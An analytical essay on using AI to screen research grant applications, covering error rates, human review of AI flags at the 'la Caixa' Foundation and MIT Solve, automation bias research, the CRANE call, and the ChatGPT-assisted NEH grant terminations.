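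The funder would therefore lose about nine of the 100 applications that its reviewers would have liked most. If it rejected 200 applications at random, it would lose 20.

The same calculation works for other cut-offs and for a better screen:

| Share rejected by the AI | Share of top tenth lost at correlation 0.26 | At correlation 0.5 | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 5% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 5% |
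| Lowest 10% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 10% |
| Lowest 20% | 9% | 2.6% | 20% |
| Lowest 50% | 32% | 16% | 50% |

Individual reviewers disagree so much that the scores of a second group of three human reviewers would have a correlation of roughly 0.5 with the first group's. If the funder had this second group review every application instead of the AI, and rejected the fifth they scored lowest, it would still lose two or three of the first group's top 100.

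The 9% estimate also depends on the standard used to identify the top applications. Some applications reach the top 100 by luck, because the average of three reviewers' scores is a noisy measure. The loss would be about 5% if measured against what a very large group of reviewers would agree on, and about 12% against the panel's scores, though the second figure is probably too high because the panel scored only shortlisted applications. How many applications count as "top" matters less. UKRI funds about a fifth of the applications it assesses, and the AI's lowest fifth would contain about 11% of the reviewers' top fifth.

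I would trust the first assumption least. If weak applications are easy to recognise, for example because they have no method, the screen will do better at the bottom of the ranking than its overall correlation suggests. It will do worse if it gives low scores to excellent but unusual ideas. The overall correlation doesn't show which of these is happening, so a funder should count how many of the old applications that the screen ranks lowest were successful.

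After a false rejection, the grant money goes to another applicant. If that applicant's project is nearly as good, research as a whole loses little, but the rejected applicant could lose a lot more. Trattner and LaRosa describe a 2018 Dutch study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, which compared early-career researchers just above and just below a funding threshold. Their review scores were nearly identical, but over the next eight years the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. The gap arose partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The study did not involve AI and covers only one country, but it suggests that a funder can't assume a wrongly rejected researcher will succeed next time.

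### Whether a stronger model would do better

Much larger and more capable models than Gemma 3 27B are now available, and there is plenty of room for improvement. A model that perfectly predicted the opinion reviewers share would correlate with the average of three reviewers at about 0.7, compared with 0.26 in the study. Yusuf and colleagues regard their correlations as conservative because the models lacked information that the reviewers had. They cite earlier work on applications to a physics facility, where correlations ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 depending on the year and the tool, but those applications were much more specialised than the ones in an open research call.

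The study gives only weak support for the idea that larger models perform better. The smallest version of Gemma was much worse than the largest at matching reviewers' scores. But DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, both slightly larger than the best Gemma model, did worse than it despite their step-by-step reasoning. Giving a model more text may not help either, since in a small study of Swedish applications the same Gemma model did better with titles and summaries than with full texts.

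Reviewers also know things that aren't in the application. A specialist may have heard that another laboratory tried the same method and failed. A stronger model might supply more of this information, but it can't supply what nobody has published.

A model can match past reviewers by copying their biases, so a higher correlation would not always mean better judgement. For example, *AI assisted pre screening of biomedical research proposals* warns that an algorithm that rewards readable prose could disadvantage applicants who are not native English speakers. Applicants can also learn to write what a screen rewards, so a model that did well on old applications may do worse once people know it is in use.

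Funders considering a newer model should therefore test it on their own past applications before relying on it. Results from the four UK calls suggest that they should also test each field separately. The model's correlations with both reviewers and panel members were higher in the two EPSRC calls than in the two ESRC calls, perhaps because the human experts also agreed with each other more in the EPSRC calls.

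### How many applications to flag

Each increase in the cut-off saves fewer reviews per top-100 application lost than the one before. Suppose each of the 1,000 applications would have three reviewers. At a correlation of 0.26, rejecting the lowest 50 saves 150 reviews and loses one or two of the top 100, or about 100 reviews saved for each one lost. Raising the number of rejections from 200 to 500 saves another 900 reviews but loses another 23 of the top 100, or about 39 reviews saved for each one lost.

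If nobody will check the rejections, these figures support a very low cut-off. I would be reluctant to go above 5% with a screen no better than Gemma, and even 5% would need a good reason.

A funder can flag more applications if people check every flag. The limit is then how many applications those people can read properly, which depends on how many reviewers each application needs. In 2025, the "la Caixa" Foundation flagged 122 of 714 applications (17%) and had people check them, according to *When AI rejects your grant proposal*.

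A funder can also reduce the number of applications before any screening. UKRI plans to do this more often. In one recent competition it let each research organisation lead only one application, and in another it set limits based on the number of research staff (Salmon, 2026, *The challenges of grant assessment reform*). Universities then have to choose which proposals to submit. A review of peer review commissioned by UKRI warned that some universities may have less experience of selecting proposals and may choose badly. A strong proposal rejected at this stage never reaches the funder, so it won't be counted among the funder's false rejections.

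Institutional limits do have one advantage over an AI cut-off, because researchers can find out before they write a full proposal that they will not be able to apply. With an AI screen, they have to write the proposal first.

### The CRANE call

CRANE's call shows what can happen when a funder leaves these choices vague. CRANE is a network that EPSRC funds to strengthen UK cybersecurity research. In June 2026 it invited its members to apply for grants of up to £50,000 from a total of about £580,000, enough for 11 grants at the maximum.

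In the call document, CRANE told applicants that it "may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It also said that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that award panel members would make the final ranking decisions. CRANE planned to recruit the reviewers from its own members. Applications closed on 31 July, and CRANE expected to announce the results by 11 September, which left six weeks for the whole process.

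The document did not specify whether "initial assessment" meant checking word limits, advising reviewers or rejecting proposals. It gave no cut-off and no figure for the share of applications the AI might remove.

On 25 September, Times Higher Education reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before any human read them, and that academics were dismayed. CRANE had written that "reviewers and panel members will assess applications" against seven criteria, including novelty, deliverability and value for money. No reviewer had done this for the rejected half, so there was no review for which anyone could be accountable. CRANE could argue that it had kept to the same document's wording about AI, since it had mentioned initial assessment and the panel could still rank the remaining proposals.

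CRANE had some reason to use AI because its grants were small. Three expert reviews of a £10,000 proposal can cost a noticeable fraction of the grant, and Yusuf and colleagues include small grants among their possible exceptions. The share of proposals it rejected is much harder to defend. If CRANE's tool was about as accurate as Gemma, rejecting half the proposals would have lost nearly a third of the ones reviewers would have put in the top tenth. Even a tool with a correlation of 0.5 would have lost about a sixth. No accuracy figures for CRANE's tool appear to be public, so it may have been better or worse than either.

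The criticism also reached UKRI, EPSRC's parent body. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Ian Chapman, had promised to keep "expert human judgement at the heart of every decision". CRANE's own call had invited research on how to avoid automation bias and keep meaningful human control when people work with AI.

By 5 October, CRANE had committed to redoing the review. According to Times Higher Education, it would look again at all the applications, including those that had passed the AI screen. This is fairer than reviewing only the rejected half, because the two halves compete for the same money and a panel needs to compare them. But applicants who had passed the first time could now lose. Projects were due to start between October and December 2026, so a long second review could delay them.

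Neither CRANE nor UKRI appears to have published the outcome since. The new review should show how many of the proposals that the AI rejected are good enough to fund, which is evidence that funders lack. For a fair test, the new reviewers should not know which proposals the AI rejected. CRANE said in the call document that it would keep a record of its decision-making until 2030, so if CRANE does not compare the AI's rejections with the new reviewers' decisions, an auditor should still be able to.

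## Sending AI rejections to human reviewers

CRANE's AI rejected proposals that nobody had read. The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona also uses AI to pick out weak proposals, but two people look at each one before the foundation rejects it. This is the best-documented procedure of its kind. The foundation is a private charity, and its programme is fairly narrow, funding biomedical research in Spain and Portugal with up to €500,000 for one organisation or €1 million for a consortium. About one applicant in twenty wins. A public funder with a broader call and a higher success rate should not expect the same numbers.

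### How the foundation's models flag a proposal

The programme began in 2017, so the foundation had several years of proposals that peer reviewers had scored from 1 to 8. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues, who work for the foundation and its contractors, describe how the foundation used these proposals to train three small language models. Each model predicts whether a new proposal belongs in the bottom, middle or top class. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54, the middle class 5.54 to 6.19, and the top class anything higher. The models' input includes the scientific text but no personal or institutional details.

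A proposal is flagged only if all three models put it in the bottom class. In a 2022 pilot, this rule flagged 116 of 546 proposals. Requiring agreement from two models would have flagged 160, and requiring only one would have flagged 216. Unanimity probably protects applicants less than it seems to, because two of the three models are versions of BioLinkBERT and are likely to share mistakes.

The middle class is also only 0.65 points wide, which is very narrow for such noisy scores. A proposal that scored 5.4 may be no worse than one that scored 5.6, but the models learn to treat the first as one of the weakest.

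The foundation retrains the models every year, which requires a long series of similar proposals. Its innovation programme had too few proposals, and their structure and the evaluation criteria varied too much, so the foundation could not use the same approach there. Public funders that often redesign their calls would have the same problem.

A new programme can manage without a screen of this kind. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *HealthCare Research 2026 Call eligibility evaluation guidelines* describe only a check of formal requirements before peer review. According to the Foundation's *Results of the Call* for that programme, the check removed 94 of 579 proposals (16%), and at least three experts reviewed each of the other 485. The check removed a larger share of proposals than the AI and its human reviewers removed from the biomedical call in the same year.

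### What the two reviewers decide

Each flagged proposal goes to two "eligibility reviewers", who have served on the programme's selection committees and know what kind of project usually wins. They also know that the AI has flagged the proposal. Each reviewer decides whether there is a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, but does not score it. A reasonable doubt from either reviewer is enough to reinstate the proposal.

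Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say reviewers must understand that wrongly confirming a flag costs far more than wrongly reinstating a weak proposal.

The models give no reasons for a flag, so the foundation developed a way to show which parts of the text influenced it. Software runs the models on each section separately, then on the whole proposal with one section left out at a time. A chart shows the results as quality scores, where a higher score means a lower probability of the bottom class. In one example, the score was higher without the section on ethical and social issues. A reviewer can tell from this that the section lowered the score, but not why.

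Carbonell Cortés and colleagues regard the system's weak explanations as its main limitation. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) reports that in July 2025 the foundation was still planning public access to the algorithm and a project to improve the explanations.

A rejected applicant gets an email and has no right of appeal. Under the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Rules for participation CaixaResearch Health Call 2025*, a researcher rejected at this stage could apply again the next year. But according to the Foundation's *CaixaResearch Health Call* (2026), the project leader and principal investigators of a proposal rejected at this stage in 2026 cannot lead one in the 2027 round, a restriction that could apply to five people in a consortium.

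The same ban applies to researchers whose 2026 proposals scored below 5.50 in full peer review. But at least three experts assessed those proposals in detail, while proposals rejected after AI screening had an AI flag and two quick readings. A false rejection can now deny a researcher the chance to lead a proposal in two successive rounds.

### The 2022 pilot

The pilot is the foundation's only direct evidence of how this procedure affects good proposals. The foundation ran the AI alongside its normal competition, and the AI's flags did not affect the outcome. Every proposal still went to full peer review, so the foundation could later check which winners it would have lost under the procedure.

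The eligibility reviewers received all 216 proposals that at least one model had put in the bottom class, plus 13 that none had. They knew that some of the proposals had not been flagged. Of the 116 that all three models had put in the bottom class, the reviewers would have reinstated 30 and rejected 86.

None of the 30 got as far as an interview in the real competition. One of the 86 won a grant.

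These results favor the models. At a success rate of about 5%, 116 proposals chosen at random would have included about six winners on average, and one or none only about 2% of the time.

The results are less encouraging about the human check. The two reviewers returned 30 of the AI's rejections to the competition, none of which succeeded, and both missed the only winner among the rejections. One case is far too few to estimate how often reviewers would miss others, but it was the kind of case they were there to catch. The project was very different from the usual winners, and the experts who reviewed it in full also had mixed opinions because they thought its impact would be too local.

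The reviewers also rejected a second eventual winner, one of the 13 that the AI had not flagged. Its description was unusual too. People who read quickly and look for the usual kind of project can make this mistake on their own.

### What the later rounds show

The foundation began using the flags for real in 2023. It has since allowed reviewers to overturn a substantial share of them:

| Round | Proposals | Flagged | Reinstated | Rejected |
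|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (pilot) | 546 | 116 (21%) | 30 (26% of flags) | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 (20%) | 35 (36% of flags) | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 (17%) | 46 (38% of flags) | 76 |

The 2025 figures for flagged and reinstated proposals come from *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a report in *Nature*. The "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* for that round confirms the 76 rejections and shows that 284 experts reviewed the remaining 638 proposals, 34 of which won funding.

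Reviewers reinstate a proposal when they have a doubt, and most doubts turn out to be unfounded, so the 38% is not the AI's error rate. Only one of the 35 proposals reinstated in 2023 reached the interviews, and it did not win. In that round 85 of the 493 proposals were interviewed, so 35 average ones would have produced about six interviews. The foundation does not appear to have said whether any of the 46 proposals reinstated in 2025 won.

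The other error is rejecting a good proposal. Nobody knows how often this happened among the 76 rejections, because nobody reviewed those proposals in full. If the foundation had removed 76 proposals at random, it would have lost about four winners, since 34 of 714 won. The pilot suggests that the real loss was smaller, because one of its 86 rejections was a winner, and at that rate the 76 would include about one. But one case in 86 is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 6%, so the loss in 2025 could plausibly have been between none and nearly five winners.

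In the pilot, one of the proposals that the AI screened out was selected. This contradicts the claim by Ines Bouzón-Arnáiz, who works for the foundation, that "We are taking away proposals that have no chance of being finally selected." Public funders should be cautious too, because automated screening could exclude promising proposals before experts see them, as research by Nagarajappa and colleagues (2026) on a national programme in India, cited by Technopolis Group, found.

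In 2026 the foundation received 800 proposals. According to the "la Caixa" Foundation's *Results of the Call* for 2026, it rejected 78 after both reviewers confirmed the AI's flag, and one flagged applicant withdrew. The foundation did not say there how many flags the reviewers overturned, which makes the results harder to compare with earlier years. It funded 32 projects, according to Europa Press' *Unizar lidera un proyecto pionero que usará IA para anticipar el comportamiento*.

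The same results allow a rough check for differences between men and women. This stage removed 39 of the 351 proposals led by women (11%) and 38 of the 442 led by men (9%), including the withdrawal. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four, so a single round is weak evidence of a real difference. The same gap over several rounds would be a reason to investigate both the models and the reviewers.

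### The reviewers' own doubts

At a workshop the foundation held after the pilot, the people who had reviewed the flags asked what criteria the AI used. The foundation told them that the models have no criteria and only pick up statistical similarities with past proposals. An unusually innovative proposal could therefore be flagged because it resembles nothing that has scored well before. The reviewers thought their instructions should put much more emphasis on this risk.

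They also worried that the models would copy the prejudices of the fairly small group of experts who review for the programme every year. Removing names from the text may not prevent this, because writing style may reveal an applicant's first language. The foundation had looked for systematic bias in its past reviews, for example by gender or geography, and found none, but it is still trying to bring in new reviewers more often.

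Some reviewers thought that knowing about the flag would make them less neutral, and discussed whether the foundation should hide it. The foundation refused, arguing that reviewers who did not know about the flag would have no AI recommendation to doubt and would have to assess the proposal fully, which would defeat the purpose. This is a strong argument against hiding the flag from everyone on every proposal, but a weaker one against mixing in some unflagged proposals, which the foundation had already done in the pilot.

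Many of the reviewers questioned whether the exercise was worth the money for so few rejections. They suggested a lottery among all proposals that passed the initial screening. The foundation replied that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature, so a lottery could fund poor work. It also hoped that larger funders would adopt the method and save more.

### What reviewers miss when they read only the flags

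The foundation's eligibility reviewers read only the proposals that the AI has flagged, so they can restore a good proposal but cannot remove a weak one that the AI has missed. If 30% of the 430 proposals that went to peer review in 2023 were immature, the AI screen and its reviewers let through about 130 immature proposals and removed 63.

Checking only the AI's rejections does little harm in a competition, because every proposal that passes gets a full review later. Checking only the AI's flags is riskier when an agency uses it to monitor existing grants, since there may be no later review. For example, if two grantees overpay for lumber by the same amount and HUD's tool for finding unusual payments flags only one, an official who reads only the flags may penalise that grantee and never learn about the other. The official's decision could be correct on the file and still treat the two unequally.

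One-sided review also affects what the AI learns. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that proposals rejected at screening should count as examples of the bottom group in later training, even though they have no peer review scores. If two reviewers wrongly confirm a flag on an unusual project, the next version of the model could learn to flag more projects like it. Later reviewers would then see more of these flags and have no record of such a project succeeding.

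In 2023, proposals that only one or two of the models put in the bottom class went on to peer review as usual, which gives the foundation some useful evidence about its AI rejections. Only one of these proposals reached the interviews, and it did not win a grant. Of the proposals with full reviews, they are the most similar to the rejected ones. If they started to win grants, the foundation would have good reason to doubt the rejections that all the models agreed on as well.

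### MIT Solve's three categories

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports social projects, screens applications with an AI tool. The tool estimates the probability that each application will pass screening, then sorts it into "Pass", "Fail" or "To Review". Staff decide only the "To Review" cases, so an application can be rejected without anyone reading it, whereas at "la Caixa" a person always reads the applications that the AI would reject.

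MIT Solve had first tested a system based on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model with reviewers of varying experience. *The Future of Grant-Making*, by Wagh and Hanna, reports that the system was most reliable on basic requirements, such as whether a proposal matched the right region. Less experienced reviewers made more consistent decisions with its help, while experienced reviewers used it more selectively. The system did not make individual reviews much faster, so any large time saving would have to come from applications that nobody read.

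In the first year of real use, staff rejected most of the "To Review" applications, from 59% in the economic prosperity category to 73% in health. Only 3% of them became semifinalists, and under 1% became finalists or won. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* cites this as a reason to consider letting the tool reject more applications by itself. As with the foundation's reinstated proposals, few of the applications that staff kept advanced far. But if staff stop reading the "To Review" applications, MIT Solve will stop learning which ones would have succeeded.

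MIT Solve staff re-examined 80 applications that the tool had passed or failed, and agreed with it on 70. Of the other ten, the tool had passed eight that staff would have failed and failed two that staff would have passed. After a closer look at those two, staff decided that the tool had been right about one and wrong about the other, although they did not think the wrongly rejected application would have reached the semifinals.

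The 88% agreement rate is weak evidence about false rejections, because MIT Solve does not report how many of the 80 applications were fails. If there were 40 fails, one error would mean a rate of 2.5%, but the true rate could be as high as 13%. An auditor should ask for the number of rejected applications in such a sample before relying on the agreement rate.

MIT Solve also compared the reasons for rejection. Among applications that both the tool and staff failed, staff thought at least one of the tool's listed reasons was wrong in 53% of cases. The mistakes were most often about how well the idea fitted the challenge or how it used technology. The tool did better at writing general explanations. Staff judged 63% of these clear and accurate enough to send to applicants, but MIT Solve is not yet ready to send them.

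Reviewers who check flags should be careful with the AI's reasons and look at the proposal itself before deciding whether the AI is right. A proposal might be weak even if the AI's reason is wrong, so disproving the reason does not settle the case. A reviewer who finds the reason convincing may also stop reading before reaching the proposal's strengths.

### How many reviewers make a score reliable

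Even careful reviewers disagree. In the UK applications that Yusuf and colleagues examined, two reviewers' scores had a correlation of only 0.24. More reviewers make the average score more reliable, and a standard formula, called Spearman-Brown, gives the size of the improvement. If *r* is the correlation between two reviewers and *k* is the number of reviewers, then:

reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

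Reliability here means the expected correlation between the average scores of two groups of *k* reviewers. The formula treats each score as the sum of an opinion that all reviewers share and a personal part that differs randomly between them. With a correlation of 0.24, the shared part accounts for 24% of the variation in a single reviewer's scores and the personal part for 76%. Averaging does not change the shared part but divides the variation from the personal part by *k*. With two reviewers, the personal variation falls to 38% of a single reviewer's total variation, so the shared part makes up 24 ÷ (24 + 38), or 39%, of the variation in the average score.

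| Reviewers | Reliability of their average score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 13 | 0.80 |

A reliability of 0.8 is a common target for important decisions about individuals. A large funder could not feasibly reach it by assigning thirteen reviewers to each application. UKRI assessed 30,550 applications in 2024–25, so it would have needed almost 400,000 reviews.

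With the UK panel members' correlation of 0.38, seven people would be enough for a reliability of 0.8. But the formula would count all agreement as reliability, including any agreement on mistakes that the members had all taken from the earlier reviews.

Other research also casts doubt on the reliability of grant review. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications and found essentially no agreement about their quality. All 25 had eventually won funding, so they were probably harder to tell apart than a typical set of applications. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) also studied NIH proposals and concluded that a reliable score would require far more than the usual three reviewers.

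Whether a particular proposal would have won is partly luck, which limits how exactly anyone can count false rejections. In 2020, the strongest proposals to the "la Caixa" Foundation moved by an average of 3.79 places out of 12 between the remote reviewers' ranking and the ranking after interviews. Shuffling 12 proposals at random would move them by an average of 3.97 places. The proposals were hard to separate because they were all strong, and some of the movement may reflect real information from the interviews.

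A funder can save effort by adding reviewers only where they could change the result. In its HealthCare call, the "la Caixa" Foundation sends a proposal to a fourth reviewer if the first three disagree strongly and it still has a chance of reaching the interviews. The Croatian Science Foundation's rules also allow another review when scores are far apart. According to Srednja.hr, the foundation's appeals committee said that the funder used this option too rarely and that reviewers asked to reconcile their scores often left them unchanged.

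### Why two reviewers need to make different mistakes

To check a flag, reviewers only have to notice that a proposal might be good, which does not require a reliable score. Under the "la Caixa" rule, only one of them has to notice, so a second reviewer helps less if the two tend to miss the same proposals.

Suppose each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 30% of false rejections. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false rejection in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.4, this rises by 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 8.4 percentage points, to about 17%. The second reviewer still helps, but almost twice as many mistakes remain as when the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

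| Reviewers, any of whom can reinstate | False rejections that stand, independent mistakes | With mistakes correlated at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 3 | 3% | 12% |

The last figure is based on the assumptions that some proposals are hard for every reviewer to recognise and that this difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common model for probabilities that vary.

The rule for reinstating a proposal matters as much as the number of reviewers. If both reviewers had to object before a proposal could return, a false rejection would stand whenever either of them missed it. That would happen 51% of the time if their mistakes were independent and 43% if they were correlated, and both rates are worse than with one reviewer.

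Mistakes at "la Caixa" are probably correlated, for several reasons. Both reviewers know about the flag. Both come from past selection committees and were chosen because they know what usually wins, which makes them likely to overlook the same unusual projects. The models learned from past peer reviewers' scores, so they may flag those same projects. The two winners that the reviewers rejected in the pilot were both unusual, although the AI had flagged only one.

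A funder can make two reviewers' mistakes more independent without paying for more reviews. It can hide each reviewer's answer from the other until both have finished, and choose one reviewer from outside the usual group who knows the field but is less familiar with the funder's habits.

The one-doubt rule also makes reviewers appear to disagree with the AI more than they do. Two reviewers with independent opinions would together reinstate 38% of flagged applications if each had doubts about only 21% of them. If their opinions had a correlation of 0.4, each would need to have doubts about roughly 26% to reach the same combined rate. An auditor should therefore look at each reviewer's record as well as the combined rate.

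### Reading time

In 2025, two reviewers at the foundation read each flagged application, for a total of 244 readings. They rejected 76 applications, which saved at least 228 full reviews. Because there were more readings than reviews saved, the foundation came out ahead only because a reading takes less time than a full review.

How much time the foundation saved depends on how thorough the readings were. If a full review takes four hours and a reading takes 30 minutes, the readings took 122 hours and saved 912, a net saving of 9% of the time needed to review all 714 proposals in full. If a reading takes two hours, the readings took 488 hours and the net saving falls to 5%. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call the reviewers' evaluation "superficial", so the 30-minute estimate is probably closer.

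The foundation could save some time by sending the second reviewer only the proposals the first would reject. That would have cut the 244 readings to about 215. But the foundation would also lose the second opinion on every proposal the first reviewer reinstated, and those opinions help show whether the two reviewers are making the same mistakes.

Each extra reviewer saves fewer top applications than the one before. In the earlier example, the screen flagged 200 of 1,000 applications, including nine of the reviewers' top 100. With mistakes correlated at 0.4, one reviewer would leave 2.7 of those nine rejected, two would leave 1.6 and three would leave 1.1. The first 200 readings save about six top applications, the next 200 save about one, and the third 200 save about half of one.

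Whether one more good application is worth 200 readings depends on the size of the grants. It almost certainly isn't for a £10,000 grant. With grants as large as the foundation's, it is less obvious whether the readings are worthwhile and how much doubt should be enough to reinstate a proposal.

The "la Caixa" Foundation's whole selection process costs about 3% of the money it awards. The foundation awarded €25.3 million to 33 projects in 2023, according to its *Results of the Call* for that year, so selection cost roughly €760,000, or about €1,500 for each proposal submitted. The average grant was about €770,000. If a wrongly rejected project would have been worth 10% more than the one that took its place, the loss would be about €77,000, and it would be worth spending €1,500 to reinstate any proposal with more than a 2% chance of winning.

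None of the 65 proposals that reviewers reinstated in 2022 and 2023 won funding. But with so small a sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4.5%, more than double the 2% needed to justify reinstating them.

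## Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations, and how to test for it

The calculations for two or three reviewers assumed that each confirms 30% of false rejections. Nobody appears to have measured that figure for grants. It could be close to zero if reviewers read carefully and feel free to disagree, or close to 100% if they sign whatever the screen recommends.

### How review becomes nominal

Automation bias can make a reviewer reject a good application because the AI flagged it, or overlook a problem because the AI didn't flag it. Reviewers can also ignore an algorithm that is more accurate than they are, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), both tendencies make decisions worse.

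A funder can end up with nominal review without intending to. Reviewers usually see the AI's flag before they open the application, so they look for weaknesses as they read. Every proposal has some, and finding one gives the reviewer a reason to accept the flag.

Time also matters. A reviewer with four hours for 60 flagged files has four minutes for each. That is enough to read a summary and the screen's reason for flagging the file, but probably not enough to find a strength that the screen missed.

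Disagreeing with the AI is often more work for a reviewer than agreeing. Confirming a flag may take one click, while overriding it takes a written justification or a supervisor's approval. If the reinstated application then does badly, there is a record of the reviewer's mistake, whereas a wrongly confirmed flag leaves no such record.

Reviewers who don't know the subject have little basis for questioning the AI's recommendation. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did equally well with correct suggestions and much better with wrong ones, but wrong suggestions still reduced their accuracy to 46%.

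### What the experiments found

The best-known experiment on public officials, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023), found no automation bias, which it defined as following an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. It comprised three studies in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, and the third group were civil servants. Participants made imaginary decisions about teachers' jobs, using a score from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on the score.

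This result shows that people trusted the two sources about equally, but they may have trusted both too much.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in the second study, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but not in the third, which tested civil servants. They suspect the civil servants were unusually alert to the problem because the third study came shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm.

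For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some got advice from an AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The interviews also showed a need for guidance on when to override the AI.

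Choosing between job candidates is probably the closest of these tasks to screening grants. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to pick candidates with help from simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, they followed its recommendations in up to 90% of cases.

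Training may not stop reviewers from accepting wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. The group that got correct advice throughout scored about 85%, while the group that got deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%.

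However, some evidence from real decisions suggests that reviewers can resist wrong recommendations. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* studied staff who used a risk score to help screen calls to a US child abuse hotline. A software fault had made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override a recommendation.

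The hotline staff may have noticed errors that participants in experiments often missed because they did this work every day and had information from the caller that the score did not include. Each study also used a different task and a different definition of overreliance, which could explain the difference in results.

These studies looked at doctors, recruiters, bankers and, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy, but none involved grants. Grant reviewers might resist AI advice more than these groups because they are experts with strong opinions, or less because they rarely learn what a rejected project would have achieved, whereas a doctor can eventually find out that a diagnosis was wrong. A funder therefore can't apply a miss rate from these studies to its own reviewers.

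### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, a scholar of public algorithms, thinks governments rely on human oversight without good evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require it. He argues that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can adopt a tool that nobody has shown to be accurate, put an official at the end of the process and assure the public that a human decides. If the tool makes a mistake, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the tool.

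Before the agency adopts the tool, Green would require it to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

The US agencies that use AI on grants are open to this criticism. The Labor Department and HUD both promise that people make the decisions, but neither appears to have published how often its staff catch a wrong flag.

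One reply to Green is that people do catch some errors, as the hotline staff did, so his evidence shows that oversight fails under certain conditions, which agencies could change. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that a person in the process can do more than correct errors, for example by taking responsibility for the decision or treating the applicant with respect. They are right, but these roles do little for a researcher whose good proposal is rejected.

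Human decisions can also be unreliable. Ho and colleagues note that nearly half of US food assistance denials in 2023 were improper or came without adequate notice. They want agencies to compare the risk of human error with the risk of error from an automated system. Removing the AI would not remove all errors, but the comparison they propose supports Green's main demand, which is for evidence before adoption. A funder can get some of that evidence cheaply by testing its reviewers.

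### The humanities grants terminated in 2025

The most fully documented case of AI being used to flag public grants comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. In April 2025 the government terminated more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. Thirteen months later, Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled the terminations unlawful. The account below follows her *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), for which she drew on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

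In January 2025, executive orders told agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated their connection to those subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable. In March, two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over. Neither had worked in government, administered grants or reviewed humanities projects.

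Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "gay" and "melting pot", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". For grants that NEH staff had rated as not applicable, he then pasted the short descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to be yes or no, with an explanation, in under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. He and Cavanaugh never opened the grant applications.

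ChatGPT answered yes for some surprising projects, including the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of ancient Roman laws, and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert recordings. It also answered yes for a whaling museum's exhibit because the description used the word "inclusive".

NEH's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, saw the resulting spreadsheet but did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he told Fox by email that there was no justification for cancelling a project if its explanation showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox sent the termination letters himself, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. DOGE's final lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel and about 40 to keep.

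### The government's arguments and the ruling

The government argued that disputes over grant money belong in the Court of Federal Claims, not in McMahon's court. McMahon disagreed because the grantees based their claims on the Constitution and the limits of DOGE's authority, and did not ask her to enforce a contract.

The government also maintained, and McDonald testified, that he had made the final decision and DOGE had only advised him. But he had written otherwise in an email, and he could not explain why some grants had survived while others had not.

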